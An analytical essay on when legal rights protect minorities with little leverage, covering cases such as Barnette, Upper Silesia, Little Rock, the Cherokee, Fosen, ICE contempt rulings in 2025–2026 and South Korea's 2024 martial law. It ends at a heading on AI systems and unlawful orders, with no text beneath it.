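Jehovah's Witnesses are a Christian group whose members regard saluting a flag as idolatry. In November 1935 the school superintendent of Minersville, a Pennsylvania mining town, expelled ten-year-old William Gobitas and his older sister Lillian for refusing to salute. According to Bowman (2017), in *The Flag Salute Cases*, a federal judge could hear the family's claim only if more than $3,000 was at stake, and he put the cost of the children's private schooling at $3,200. The family won at trial and on appeal. The school board was short of money and ready to give in, but patriotic groups paid to take the case to the Supreme Court.

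In June 1940 the Court ruled for the board by eight votes to one in *Minersville School District v. Gobitis*. The ruling only allowed schools to require the flag salute, but it came as France was falling to Germany and many Americans feared hidden traitors. Mobs attacked Jehovah's Witnesses across the country, often with the knowledge of the police. When a reporter asked one Southern sheriff why he had not stopped a mob from stoning Witnesses, he answered, "They're traitors—the Supreme Court says so." *Jehovah's Witnesses and the First Amendment* (2019) reports 335 incidents that year against nearly 1,500 people, which some accounts misstate as nearly 1,500 attacks. The war scare would probably have caused some of this violence anyway, but the sheriff's answer suggests that a court can take away more protection than it intends to.

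Three years later, in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette*, the Court held that no school could force a child to salute. The Constitution had not changed, but two new justices had arrived, and three who had voted with the majority in 1940 had since admitted their mistake. Boden, writing for SCOTUSblog, attributes the reversal to both the mob violence and the new justices. Harlan Stone, the lone dissenter of 1940, denied that the reaction outside the courtroom had influenced the later decisions, but a conversation between two other justices makes that hard to accept completely. After the summer of 1940, William Douglas told Felix Frankfurter, who had written the *Gobitis* opinion, that Justice Hugo Black was having second thoughts. Frankfurter asked whether Black had been rereading the Constitution, and Douglas replied that he had "been reading the papers".

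The Witnesses had almost no political leverage, since they were few and generally refused to vote. But they had an organisation with a good lawyer, Hayden Covington, who chose to challenge a statewide rule because the appeal would go straight to the Supreme Court. This fits Chilton and Versteeg's finding about rights that people exercise through organisations. Protecting the Witnesses also required little of schools, which only had to leave silent children alone. West Virginia let the children return to class after it lost in the lower court, before the Supreme Court ruled.

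Robert Jackson, who wrote the *Barnette* opinion, disliked the Jehovah's Witnesses' methods and had just said so in another case. He based the decision on everyone's freedom not to profess a belief rather than on religion, which made it hard to take the protection away from Witnesses without taking it away from everyone else.

Stone privately doubted that the ruling would do much against persecution, because "the burghers of Skunk Hollow, Arkansas" would ignore whatever the Court said about Witnesses. Where local police took part in the persecution, Witnesses needed other enforcers. In Richwood, West Virginia, in June 1940, a deputy sheriff and the police chief detained seven Witnesses. Members of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, forced four of the Witnesses to drink castor oil. The Justice Department's new civil-rights section took an interest in the case, and West Virginia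 Public Broadcasting reports that a federal court convicted both officers in 1942.

### A treaty that bound the Nazis for four years

Unlike the Witnesses, who could appeal to the national government against local officials, the Jews of German Upper Silesia needed protection from the national government itself. They received some protection until 1937.

Germany and Poland divided the mining region of Upper Silesia in 1922, under a convention that guaranteed equal rights to minorities on both sides for fifteen years. The convention let individuals complain to the League of Nations. In May 1933 the League received a petition from Franz Bernheim, a Jewish man who had lost his job at a department store. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Bernheim Petition*, the Jewish organisation behind it mainly wanted to draw the world's attention to Nazi persecution. The British minister Anthony Eden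 reported Germany's answer that German laws could not override the treaty, and that any breaches were errors by subordinate officials, which Germany would correct (Hansard, 1933).

By June 1933 about 9,200 Jews lived in the region, or 0.6% of its population. *A Jewish “Nature Preserve”* (Karch, 2013) documents what they gained. Several people got their jobs back, and others received money. Jewish butchers could practise kosher slaughter, which the Nazis had banned elsewhere. One couple complained to the League in 1935 and was then allowed to marry, although the Nuremberg race laws prohibited such marriages in the rest of Germany. In 1937 officials refused another couple a marriage licence because the groom lived in Breslau, outside the protected area. Compliance was uneven, and in 1935 the police approved an anti-Jewish demonstration.

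This is unusually good evidence against the emptiness claim, because the same government, with the same hatred of Jews, treated them differently depending on which side of a legal boundary they were on. Someone who knew only what the Nazis wanted to do to Jews could not have predicted where that boundary lay.

But the German government had its own reason to keep the treaty, which also protected between 250,000 and 370,000 Germans on the Polish side. Germans owned most of the large factories and estates there. The Jews' leverage depended on those Germans and on foreign opinion.

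Everybody also knew when the protection would end. JTA's *Nazi Orator Promises Upper Silesians a Sweet Revenge on Jews in 1937* quotes a Nazi lawyer who told supporters that "our hands are tied only for a few years". Germany had meanwhile begun to deal with Poland directly, and the two governments let the convention lapse on 15 July 1937. The race laws then applied, and attacks on Jews followed. More than 1,000 Jews with Polish citizenship were treated better for another year because the Polish consul spoke up for them, but Germany expelled them in October 1938.

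Four years of partial protection still helped, because a family with an income and legal standing had a better chance of emigrating. Bernheim moved to the United States and died in New York in 1990, aged 91.

### The same soldiers under two commanders

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the US Supreme Court held that states could not segregate schools by race. Little Rock, Arkansas, planned to admit nine Black students to Central High School in September 1957. Governor Orval Faubus sent the Arkansas National Guard, the state's part-time soldiers, to turn them away. On 20 September a federal judge ordered him to stop, and he withdrew the Guard. When the students entered the school on the 23rd, the police could not hold back the crowd outside and took the students home by midday. The next day President Dwight Eisenhower sent about a thousand paratroopers and took command of the Arkansas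 Guard, which was now ordered to protect the students it had kept out.

Eisenhower was unenthusiastic about *Brown*, and in July he had said he could not imagine sending troops to enforce such an order. But now Governor Faubus of Arkansas had openly defied a federal court. "Mob rule cannot be allowed to override the decisions of our courts," Eisenhower said on television, and he complained that the country's enemies were gloating. If he had let Faubus win, other governors would have had less reason to obey him. The students had capable NAACP lawyers, and newspapers around the world ran photographs of them, but Black voters in Arkansas were far too few to remove Faubus.

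In Little Rock, soldiers got nine students into the school, but classmates harassed the students all year. After the Guard left in 1958, Governor Faubus closed the city's high schools, and local voters backed him by 19,470 to 7,561.

The closure also left white teenagers without a school. White women organised against it, business leaders joined them, and in May 1959 voters removed three segregationists from the school board. A federal court then struck down the state's school-closing law, and the schools reopened in August with a handful of Black students. Faubus had found no lawful way to keep Black students out without also shutting out white students, and that constraint probably helped the Black students as much as the paratroopers had.

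### The Cherokee and a sentence Jackson probably never said

The Cherokee also won against a state in the Supreme Court, but the president at the time wanted them removed. Georgia claimed authority over their land, where prospectors had found gold, and required white residents there to get a state licence. Two missionaries, Samuel Worcester and Elizur Butler, refused, and Georgia sentenced them to four years' hard labour. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (March 1832), the Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory and that the convictions were void.

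In April 1832, President Andrew Jackson wrote to a friend that the Supreme Court's decision against Georgia had "fell still born" because the Court could not force the state to yield. He supposedly also said, "John Marshall has made his decision; now let him enforce it," referring to the Chief Justice. That line first appeared in print in 1864, nearly twenty years after Jackson's death, in a book by the newspaper editor Horace Greeley. It also misrepresents what happened, because the Court had given Jackson no order to disobey. Its order went to a Georgia court, which ignored it, and the justices could take no further step because they had adjourned until January 1833.

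He was right about the Court's weakness. Georgia had already shown it in 1830 by hanging a Cherokee man, Corn Tassel, while the Supreme Court was waiting for the state to defend his conviction.

Late in 1832 South Carolina declared that it would not obey federal tariff laws, and Jackson threatened to use force. He needed to keep Georgia from joining South Carolina, which gave him a reason to settle the quarrel over two jailed white missionaries, but not to side with the Cherokee. His allies pressed both sides for a deal. The missionaries dropped their lawsuit, which had also carried the Cherokee's claim, and Georgia's governor released them in January 1833.

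In 1835 a small Cherokee faction signed a treaty giving up the land. The elected Cherokee government sent a protest with thousands of signatures, but the Senate ratified the treaty with the minimum number of votes required. In 1838 about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen rounded up most of the remaining Cherokee and forced them west. A common estimate is that 4,000 died.

The Cherokee had publicity, including petitions from churches and women's groups across the North, and the House of Representatives had passed President Jackson's removal policy in 1830 by only 102 votes to 97. The national government could in principle have overruled Georgia. But Jackson, who commanded the army, agreed with Georgia, and protecting the Cherokee would have denied white voters an enormous amount of land.

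### Wind turbines on winter pastures

Norway's government accepted that it had lost in court over the Fosen wind farms, but the turbines kept running. Two small communities of Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Europe, herd reindeer on the Fosen peninsula. In 2010 the state licensed wind farms on land they used for winter grazing, and in 2013 the energy ministry rejected their objections. The Ministry of Energy's *Agreement between Sør-Fosen Sijte and Fosen Vind* (2023) acknowledges that the developer then received permission to build while the dispute was still in court. On 11 October 2021, when the turbines were already running, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the licences were invalid because they violated the herders' right under a UN covenant to practise their culture.

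Formally, the case concerned how much compensation the developers owed for taking the land. Olje- og energidepartementet's *Storheia og Roan vindkraftverk* (2021), a letter from the energy ministry, explains that the Court dismissed that question because the licences were void. No judge ordered anyone to remove a turbine. The state could have respected the herders' right in 2013 by cancelling a plan, but by 2021 full compliance might have meant taking down part of Europe's largest onshore wind project, in which a state-owned company had a large share.

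The herder Leif Arne Jåma recalls in *Fem år siden Fosen-dommen* (Dunfjeld-Mølnvik and Eira, 2026) that hardly any journalists came to the Supreme Court hearing. Little changed for sixteen months after the Fosen judgment. In February 2023, young Sámi activists occupied the energy ministry, and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg joined them. The government apologised in early March and started mediation in April.

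The southern herders settled in December 2023 and the northern ones in March 2024. The turbines stay until their licences run out, and nobody can renew those licences without the herders' consent. According to Aneo, an energy company involved in the northern farm, the herders there receive seven million kroner a year until the end of 2043. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway Sami reindeer herders reach partial agreement over Fosen wind farm* gives the same annual sum for the south. The state also promised to look for extra winter pasture elsewhere, and the Ministry of Energy's *Agreement between Nord-Fosen siida and Roan Vind* (2024) set the winter of 2026/27 as the target.

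The ruling gave the herders leverage they had lacked for twenty years. With the licences void, the developers needed either new licences or the herders' agreement. In *Agreement Reached with Reindeer Owners in Fosen (updated)*, the director of Norway's national human rights institution (NIM) said that the southern settlement "seems to repair the breach".

That judgment depends partly on the pasture, which the herders still do not have. Landbruks- og matdepartementet's *Høring* (2026), a letter from the agriculture ministry dated 1 September, opened a consultation on one possible area. The consultation runs until 26 October, and the government will decide only afterwards whether to go ahead there. Vogt and Alnes (2026), in *Rapport fra Norconsult om Fosenreinen forteller om mulige konsekvenser og interessekonflikt*, report strong opposition from people who live nearby. Energidepartementet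 (2026) quotes a report in which the southern herders warn that a planned power line could prevent their herding from recovering and would be a new human-rights violation. The turbines were still operating on the ruling's fifth anniversary.

Other herders may benefit more. In the summer of 2026, a Norwegian appeal court declared the licence for Øyfjellet, another large wind farm, invalid because nobody had properly assessed its effects on reindeer herding, according to TVN24's *Chcą przeznaczyć do uboju dziesiątki tysięcy reniferów*. But that wind farm was also already running when the court ruled.

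### Whether courts protect minorities at all

In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the American legal scholar John Hart Ely made the best-known argument for relying on judges. He argued that judges with life tenure should be better at protecting people whom majorities dislike, because they don't have to please majorities as elected officials do. According to the law review article *Protecting Disfavored Minorities*, many American theorists once held a similar view but lost faith as they watched courts fail.

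In 1957, the political scientist Robert Dahl explained why judges might not stay independent of majorities for long. A new justice had joined the Supreme Court every 22 months on average, so a president who served eight years could expect to appoint about four of the nine. Dahl examined 78 cases in which the Court had struck down federal laws and found that it rarely held out for long against a lasting majority in Congress and the White House.

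In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), Gerald Rosenberg examined what happened after minorities won in court. Ten years after *Brown*, only about 1.2% of Black children in the eleven Southern states went to school with white children. The share rose to 32% by the 1968–69 school year, after Congress had allowed the government to cut off money to segregated schools. Rosenberg concluded that courts can rarely produce social change unless other people with power support it. The legal historian Michael Klarman added that *Brown* at first made Southern politics worse, because politicians could win votes by defying it. Faubus, who had been considered a moderate, won four more elections after Little Rock. In Klarman's account, *Brown* helped mostly indirectly, when television showed white officials attacking peaceful protesters and Northern voters demanded new laws.

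Dahl counted only federal laws, which leaves an important gap in his evidence. The Gobitas children faced a school board, and the Little Rock students faced a governor. A court that never strays far from the national majority can still protect people from a local majority. Klarman agrees that the Supreme Court has often imposed a national view on places that resisted it.

*Barnette* fits this pattern less well, because the Witnesses were unpopular nationally too. The national majority probably did not care enough about silent schoolchildren to fight over them. Congress had declared in 1942 that civilians showed full respect to the flag by standing at attention, although this did not override state rules. Judges seem to have more freedom when the majority has little at stake, which helps a small group with a modest request.

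Rosenberg's own figures also give some reason to doubt his argument. The share of Black children in school with white children rose from 32% in 1968–69 to about 86% in 1970–71, after the Supreme Court ordered districts to desegregate at once. By then the government could also withhold money and was prepared to sue, so the ruling was not the only pressure on districts. But those tools had been available for several years and had achieved much less. As for backlash, white Southern politicians would probably have fought any serious attempt at desegregation, whoever ordered it. The Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, boycotted segregated buses for over a year, and the city gave in only when a Supreme Court order arrived.

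Doerfler and Moyn (2022), in *The Ghost of John Hart Ely*, ask whether judges protect minorities better than legislators do. They argue that the American record is uncertain at best, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly struck down laws that Congress passed to protect minorities. They add that courts are less willing than legislatures to enforce rights to receive something, as opposed to rights to be left alone. Given this uncertainty, they would rather trust legislatures, which can provide schools or money as well as formal equality.

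Whether their argument works for a particular group depends on how much legislative protection judges could strike down. Suppose a legislature protects a group on 30 of every 100 occasions when it needs help, and judges protect it on a fifth of the other 70, adding 14. If judges also strike down a third of the protective laws, they subtract 10 and the group is slightly better off with strong courts, but if they strike down half, they subtract 15 and it is slightly worse off. For a group with so little political support that the legislature protects it only 5 times in 100, judges who stepped in at the same rate would add 19 and could subtract at most 5.

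Doerfler and Moyn's argument is therefore strongest for large minorities that can win laws in Congress, and weakest for groups like the Witnesses. The arithmetic depends on judges being as willing to protect a group without allies as any other, which may be optimistic. It also leaves out *Gobitis*, where losing in court seems to have left the Witnesses worse off than if they had never sued.

### What the protected groups had in common

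| Group | Who held the force | Why they lent or withheld it | The group's leverage | When interests changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jehovah's Witnesses | Local police, with federal courts and prosecutors above them | Some judges regretted *Gobitis*, and leaving children alone was cheap | Good lawyers, few votes | The Court reversed itself within three years |
| Jews in Upper Silesia | The Nazi government | The treaty also protected Germans in Poland | None of their own, but foreign attention | Protection ended when the treaty expired |
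| Little Rock students | Governor, then president | The governor had defied federal authority | Lawyers and publicity | The troops left, and the governor closed the schools |
| Cherokee | Georgia, and a president who agreed with it | White voters wanted the land | Northern sympathisers | A deal freed the missionaries only |
| Fosen herders | The Norwegian state, part-owner of the project through its company | Removing turbines would have been expensive | The void licences, then protest | The state apologised and paid, but kept the turbines |

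In each of the first three cases, the people who threatened the group did not have the final say. A federal court could overrule a school board, a president could take control of a governor's soldiers, and Germany had given Poland and the League a say in how it treated its citizens. But divided command helps only if someone who can overrule the persecutor has a reason to do so. It did not save the Cherokee, because the higher commander sided with the lower one.

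Eisenhower was defending federal authority, the Nazis were looking after Germans in Poland, and Justice Jackson was defending a freedom he wanted everyone to have. None of them acted mainly out of affection for the protected group. This gives the substitution claim some support, since unpopular groups with little leverage did get protection. It also explains why the protection was so uneven. Once Germany no longer needed the treaty, nothing in the Jews' own situation gave it another reason to protect them, whereas a rule that covers every schoolchild has no end date that a later government could use to stop applying it.

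How much others had to give up to respect a right separates the cases at least as clearly. Americans gave up nothing by letting a child stand in silence, and the Nazis could delay their plans for 0.6% of a region's population. Protecting the Cherokee would have meant denying thousands of white families land they wanted. In Fosen, the right stayed the same but became expensive to enforce because construction went ahead during the lawsuit. Judges who want their rulings to matter therefore have a good reason to halt a project until they decide.

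Five cases cannot show which of these conditions is essential, and they are not a random sample. *Barnette* is famous because it became a landmark, and *Worcester* because it ended in disaster. Nobody has a list of small groups that officials quietly left alone because the law required it, or of groups that disappeared before they found a lawyer.

Selection bias most affects the evidence about publicity. All five groups attracted attention, but a group that nobody noticed would be unlikely to appear among well-known cases, whether or not the law had protected it. The timing at Fosen is better evidence that publicity mattered. The herders already had their unanimous ruling in January 2023, but the government apologised only in March, after protesters had filled the ministry's lobby and the cameras had arrived.

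## Courts and soldiers against their own government, 2024–2026

Soldiers enforced a court's order at Little Rock because the president had sent them. Judges are weaker when the president's officials disobey them. Officials have done so repeatedly in the United States since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, mostly in cases about immigrants the government wants to detain or deport. South Korea had a shorter and more dangerous conflict in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol sent soldiers to parliament and several officers did much less than he wanted.

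### Who makes arrests for a court

An American federal judge who wants to jail a disobedient official relies on the US Marshals, who guard federal courts and make arrests for them. The Marshals belong to the Justice Department and work under an attorney general whom the president can dismiss. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (2025) explains that a statute still requires them to carry out all lawful court orders, and that presidents have historically not told them to ignore contempt rulings. Nobody therefore knows what the Marshals would do if a president told them to ignore one.

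Judges use civil contempt to make someone obey a court order, through fines or jail that end when he complies, or to compensate anyone harmed by his disobedience. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience. A judge normally has to ask the government to prosecute it and can appoint another lawyer only if the government declines. The president can pardon anyone convicted of it.

In the past, judges seldom reached the point of needing the Marshals to enforce orders against the government. Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, surveyed contempt proceedings against federal agencies and officials in *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (2018). According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, he found that courts sometimes held agencies in contempt but rarely fined or jailed anyone, and that appeal courts often halted the penalties judges did impose. Parrillo argued that contempt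 findings still deterred officials by shaming them. But shame depends on what an official's colleagues think of judges. In January 2026 a judge listed nearly a hundred violations by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security. A department spokeswoman responded that "activists either in the streets or on the bench" would not deter the department.

The Rutgers law professor David Noll (2025), in *Civil Contempt Against a Defiant Executive*, argues that judges have stronger means that do not depend on the Marshals. Just Security's *When the Executive Defies the Judiciary* adds several more. All of them still need somebody's cooperation:

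| What a judge can do | Who else has to cooperate |
| --- | --- |
| Fine an official personally | Whoever collects the money, such as his bank |
| Strip him of immunity from lawsuits | Other judges, and someone to collect any damages |
| Disqualify or discipline government lawyers | Other judges and the bodies that license lawyers |
| Decide the case against the government as a penalty | The officials who have to carry out the decision |
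| Appoint deputies to make an arrest | The deputies, and any federal officers who might resist them |

Fines and professional discipline involve people whom the president does not employ, so he would have to persuade or frighten more people to escape these penalties. Deputies are a much riskier last resort. Just Security warns that they could end up in an armed standoff with federal officers. The result would then depend on who had more force, in line with the relocation claim.

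### Disobedience that costs little

*Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) reports on an Associated Press review of court records from the first 15 months of Trump's second term. Judges found the government violating their orders in at least 31 lawsuits, over matters such as mass layoffs, spending cuts and deportations. That was about one in eight of the lawsuits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked government actions. Judges had also recently identified more than 250 failures to comply in individual immigration cases. Legal scholars and former judges could remember at most a few violations in a full term of any other recent administration.

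The administration denies defying courts. A White House spokeswoman said it would "continue to comply with lawful court rulings", and Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, said officials were "generally complying, appealing and winning". The figures partly support him. Judges found no violation in about seven of every eight of these lawsuits. In 15 of the 31 where they found one, a higher court allowed the policy, limited the judge's efforts to correct or punish the disobedience, or both. Democratic presidents appointed 22 of the judges who found violations and Republican presidents 7, so some findings may reflect politics.

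But a government that wins an appeal may still have disobeyed the order while it was in force. An order binds until a court overturns it, as the House of Lords held in M's case. The White House also promised to obey only "lawful" rulings, a promise that means little if the government decides which rulings are lawful.

Some officials roughly followed the wording of court orders while defeating their purpose. A judge barred Homeland Security from making states cooperate on immigration in return for disaster relief. The department kept the condition in some grants but said it would apply only if a higher court overturned the ruling. The judge, an appointee of George W. Bush, called this "ham-handed". Another judge stopped the Education Department from ending grants for mental-health staff in schools. The department then limited the first payment to six months of funding. The school district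 in Eureka, California, says it and others have already sent layoff notices or cut positions. The department replied that the order did not forbid the limit, and the judge had not ruled on this when Thanawala wrote.

The earlier model of a ruler deciding whether to break the law helps explain why officials might take such risks. He got 2 by obeying, 8 by violating the law unopposed, and 0 if other people brought him down, which happened with probability $p$. A government that loses in court usually just has to start obeying, so it gets 2 and not 0. A violation is then worth

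$$8(1-p)+2p,$$

which is more than 2 whenever $p$ is below 1. Suppose judges add a penalty worth $c$. If $p=0.6$, a violation is worth $4.4-0.6c$, so the penalty has to be more than 4, twice what the government gets by obeying. The model leaves out the damage to the government's reputation in court, which may be considerable. Two former judges told Thanawala that judges were losing trust in the Justice Department.

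### Detainees who won

In July 2025 the administration began denying bond hearings to detained immigrants who had never been lawfully admitted. At these hearings, detainees can ask for release while their cases continue. A 1996 law prevents judges from stopping such a policy for everyone at once. Detainees therefore had to file their own petitions for habeas corpus, which ask a judge to make the government justify holding them.

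The immigrants in these cases have very little leverage, since they cannot vote and the government chooses where to hold them, often far from home. Yet they have usually won. In *266. The Attorney General Jumps the Shark (Again)*, the Georgetown law professor Steve Vladeck cites a Politico count of more than 26,600 rulings up to 17 November 2026. At least 22,150 of them, or about 83%, went against the government. By August, 469 judges had rejected the government's reading of the law and about 54 had accepted it. Most of the Trump appointees who heard these cases have also ruled against ICE.

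Detainees who won in court did not always go free. ProPublica notes that federal judges often ordered the government either to release a detainee or to offer a bond hearing. Immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department, conduct those hearings. Andrea Saenz, a former member of the board that hears appeals from immigration judges, told Law360 that they had mostly refused release in hearings ordered by federal judges, and she described such a hearing as "sort of a predetermined loss".

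Politico's count covers rulings, but some figures on releases exist for Minnesota. In March 2026 an appeals court accepted the government's detention policy, and the state's chief federal prosecutor said local judges had therefore been wrong to order about 1,000 releases. Lawyers then began arguing that the arrests themselves were illegal, for instance because officers had no warrant. FOX 9's *Trump administration won appeal for mandatory detention, but ICE keeps losing* examined 132 cases after the appeal ruling took effect. ICE released 67 of the detainees, and another 26 got bond hearings. Judges upheld detention in 33 cases.

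These releases are strong evidence against the view that legal rights are empty. ICE was holding these people and wanted to keep them, but its officers released them because a judge ordered it. The protection also reached people whom officials had no other evident reason to release, as it can if the substitution claim is right.

Courts ruled on whether immigrants were lawfully detained much more slowly in some places than in others. According to ProPublica's *These Judges Take Months to Decide If Immigrants Have Been Unlawfully Detained*, half of the resolved cases in Mississippi took 92 days or more, while courts in California and Florida usually finished within weeks. Some detainees were deported before a judge could rule, and others agreed to leave the country rather than wait. New appointments may also weaken the courts' protection of detainees over time, as Dahl's work on the Supreme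 Court would suggest. Vladeck reports that the 17 judges confirmed in Trump's second term have sided with ICE in more than 60% of their cases, about twice the rate of his first-term appointees.

### Released into the arms of the same officers

In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, then the chief federal judge in Minnesota and another Bush appointee, published a list of 96 orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *ICE Blasted by Minneapolis Judge for Violating 96 Orders* (2026). Two days earlier, he had complained that the government had sent thousands of agents to the state without preparing for the lawsuits that were sure to follow. The prosecutor's office blamed the "enormous burden" the cases had placed on its lawyers, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Federal judges rebuke Trump ICE detention policy* (2026). Schiltz corrected the list in February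 after the government disputed it. Some cases dropped out, but the number of violated orders hardly changed, and newer cases raised the total above 200.

Overload can explain a missed deadline, but not the re-arrest of Ramon Quintero Alvarez in Colorado. Judge Charlotte Sweeney ordered ICE to free him in October 2026 after government lawyers failed to justify his detention. He walked out through the lobby, and officers waiting outside arrested him again. IBTimes UK's *Judge Finds ICE in Contempt After Officers Rearrest Man* (2026) traces the instruction from the acting field office director, Nathan Rasper, through his deputy to Nichole Black, an assistant director. Black testified that she thought letting him outside for a moment satisfied the order. Court filings listed 18 such re-arrests in Colorado.

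On 18 November Sweeney held Black and the government in civil contempt and wrote that the practice "made a mockery of court orders". She imposed no penalty because Rasper had testified that he had stopped the practice, according to Aspen Public Radio's *ICE ‘made a mockery of court orders’ in Colorado, federal judge says*. *Judge blasts ICE over “ridiculous” justification for migrant arrest* (Rahman, 2026) reports that another Colorado judge warned ICE that rearresting a different freed man without a hearing could lead to contempt proceedings.

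AframNews reports that on 26 October a Pennsylvania judge, Maureen Kelly, held higher officials in civil contempt: the attorney general, the homeland security secretary and a local ICE director. ICE agents had arrested Nain Vasquez Gonzalez in June, two months after a court had freed him, and held him for about 11 hours. They had apparently mistaken him for someone else, partly because of facial-recognition software. Kelly ordered the officials to pay his legal costs, much as the Home Office had to pay M's.

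All of this fits Parrillo's history, in which judges find contempt but rarely punish it. Still, officials changed course when judges made them explain themselves. Rasper stopped the re-arrests after a colleague had to testify. In Minnesota, ICE missed a deadline to give a man a bond hearing or release him, and let him go only after Schiltz ordered the agency's acting director to appear in court. Summoning a senior official works well for one detainee, but a judge cannot do it in thousands of cases. It may also fail with an official willing to defy a judge in public. In August a Louisiana judge found that Vernon Liggins, a senior ICE official, had knowingly violated an order (Nolan, 2026, *Louisiana judge holds ICE official in contempt*).

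These violations appear to be a small part of the whole record. *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders* (Pompilio and Wittes, 2026) presented a national database in April, and within a week *Katherine Pompilio on Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* (Roberts, Pompilio and Patja, 2026) put the total above 350. Many violations never reach such a list, but even 2,000 such cases would be less than a tenth of the 22,150 rulings the government has lost.

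### The planes to El Salvador

The most serious dispute began on 15 March 2025, when James Boasberg, the chief federal trial judge in Washington, barred the government from handing Venezuelan migrants over to El Salvador under an eighteenth-century wartime law. During the hearing he told officials to turn around any planes already in the air. Two planes flew on, and the men spent four months in a prison where, their lawyers say, guards regularly beat them. The administration denies that it violated the order.

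The Supreme Court set Boasberg's order aside three weeks later, ruling that the migrants should have sued in Texas. He replied that the government had still been required to obey the order until then, and found probable cause for criminal contempt. Appeals then held up his inquiry. *Court orders DC judge to end criminal contempt inquiry into Trump officials* (Cole, 2026) reports that the full federal appeals court in Washington let him resume in November 2025, but a three-judge panel of that court ended the inquiry 2–1 in April 2026. The majority, both Trump appointees, thought he was intruding on national security decisions. They also noted that he had told officials aloud to turn the planes around but had forbidden the handover only in a later written order.

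The full court heard the case again on 29 September 2026. A Justice Department lawyer argued that only a prosecutor may investigate a crime. Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry* reports that he suggested Boasberg refer the former homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, for contempt and do nothing further. The department itself would normally handle that prosecution. Judge Cornelia Pillard said the case was about whether courts are "at the mercy of the executive". Boston 25 News described many of the judges as deeply sceptical of the government. There was no sign of a ruling by the end of November, when Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Showdown This Week* described Boasberg's inquiry as still hamstrung.

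In a separate contempt inquiry in Chicago, the conservative legal scholar William Baude advised the judge that courts may appoint and supervise their own prosecutors, especially when the government is accused. If higher courts agree, officials could no longer rely on their own department to drop the case, though the president could still pardon them.

### Seoul, 3 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol's opponents controlled South Korea's parliament, the National Assembly, and were blocking his budget and impeaching his officials. At about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, he declared martial law on television. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. But the constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it, so at least 151 of them had to reach the chamber and vote before soldiers could stop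 them.

Police blocked the gates, and members climbed over the fence, including the 67-year-old Speaker, Woo Won-shik. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed himself on the way and asked citizens to come. Thousands came, and some stood in front of military vehicles. Inside, Assembly staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers.

Several officers also slowed the operation. Special forces needed permission to fly their helicopters over central Seoul, and Colonel Kim Moon-sang of the Capital Defense Command refused it because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. Army headquarters overrode him about 40 minutes later. The first helicopters landed shortly before midnight, a little over an hour before the vote. Without the delay, the soldiers would have had well over 50% more time before the vote and would have arrived when fewer members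 were inside.

Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, from the same command, testified that his superior told him to go in and bring the members out. He asked for the order to be reconsidered and told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way to the Assembly. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag people out. Kwak's soldiers broke windows and entered the building but never forced their way into the chamber. Hong Jang-won, a deputy head of the intelligence service, said he did not help after another commander read him a list of politicians to arrest.

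At about 1 a.m., 190 members, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon complied at about 4.30 a.m. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to the citizens who resisted and to the soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively.

Officers who might face prosecution had a reason to exaggerate their reluctance afterwards, and not everyone was reluctant. Police blocked the gates, and intelligence soldiers entered an election commission building and photographed its servers. But the helicopters' delay and the undisturbed vote can be established without relying on anyone's account of his own motives.

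Yoon's arrest also depended on the people enforcing it. A court issued a warrant, but on 3 January 2025 his bodyguards and some soldiers formed a human wall and turned the investigators away. When the investigators returned with thousands of police on 15 January, most of the bodyguards did not resist, and the investigators arrested Yoon. A court later sentenced him to five years in prison, partly for using the bodyguards to obstruct his arrest. On 19 February 2026 a Seoul trial court found that he had sent troops to paralyse the Assembly, convicted him of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. His defence minister received 30 years and the national police chief 12. Yoon maintained that he had only meant to warn the public about the opposition, and he appealed.

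### When refusing makes a difference

Seoul is the clearest evidence so far against discretion, the claim that protection lasts only while whoever commands the force wants it to. Yoon tried to withdraw protection from the Assembly and failed because other people refused to cooperate. But the Assembly had power of its own, since its majority had won an election eight months earlier and its members could summon a crowd by phone. The American detainees are a better test of what law does for people without leverage, and their protection was broad but less reliable than the Assembly's.

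Refusal was also more useful in Seoul because the operation needed many people to act within a few hours. In the earlier example, an illegal order needed five offices to comply. Each had a 24% chance of refusing, so at least one refused about 75% of the time. If any one of five officers could carry out the order alone, it would fail only if all five refused, which would happen less than once in a thousand times. Re-arresting a man outside a detention centre is closer to this second kind of order, since a willing colleague can replace an officer who refuses.

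Korean officers could also see more easily than Nichole Black that something was wrong. The constitution let the Assembly end martial law, and soldiers were on their way to stop it from voting. Black had a direct order from her superiors and a vague belief that such arrests were allowed. She also had less reason to fear a later trial. South Korea had convicted two former presidents in 1996 for their part in an earlier coup and the killing of protesters, so Korean officers could expect that they might one day face trial themselves. Dragu and Polborn modelled this mechanism, though nobody can show how much it influenced officers that night.

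Immigration detainees in the United States depend more on the higher courts than on whether officers refuse orders. Two appeals courts, including the one that covers Texas, have accepted the government's detention policy. If the Supreme Court also accepted it, ICE could hold most of these detainees without a bond hearing and without disobeying any court.

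## Tests of whether AI systems refuse unlawful orders

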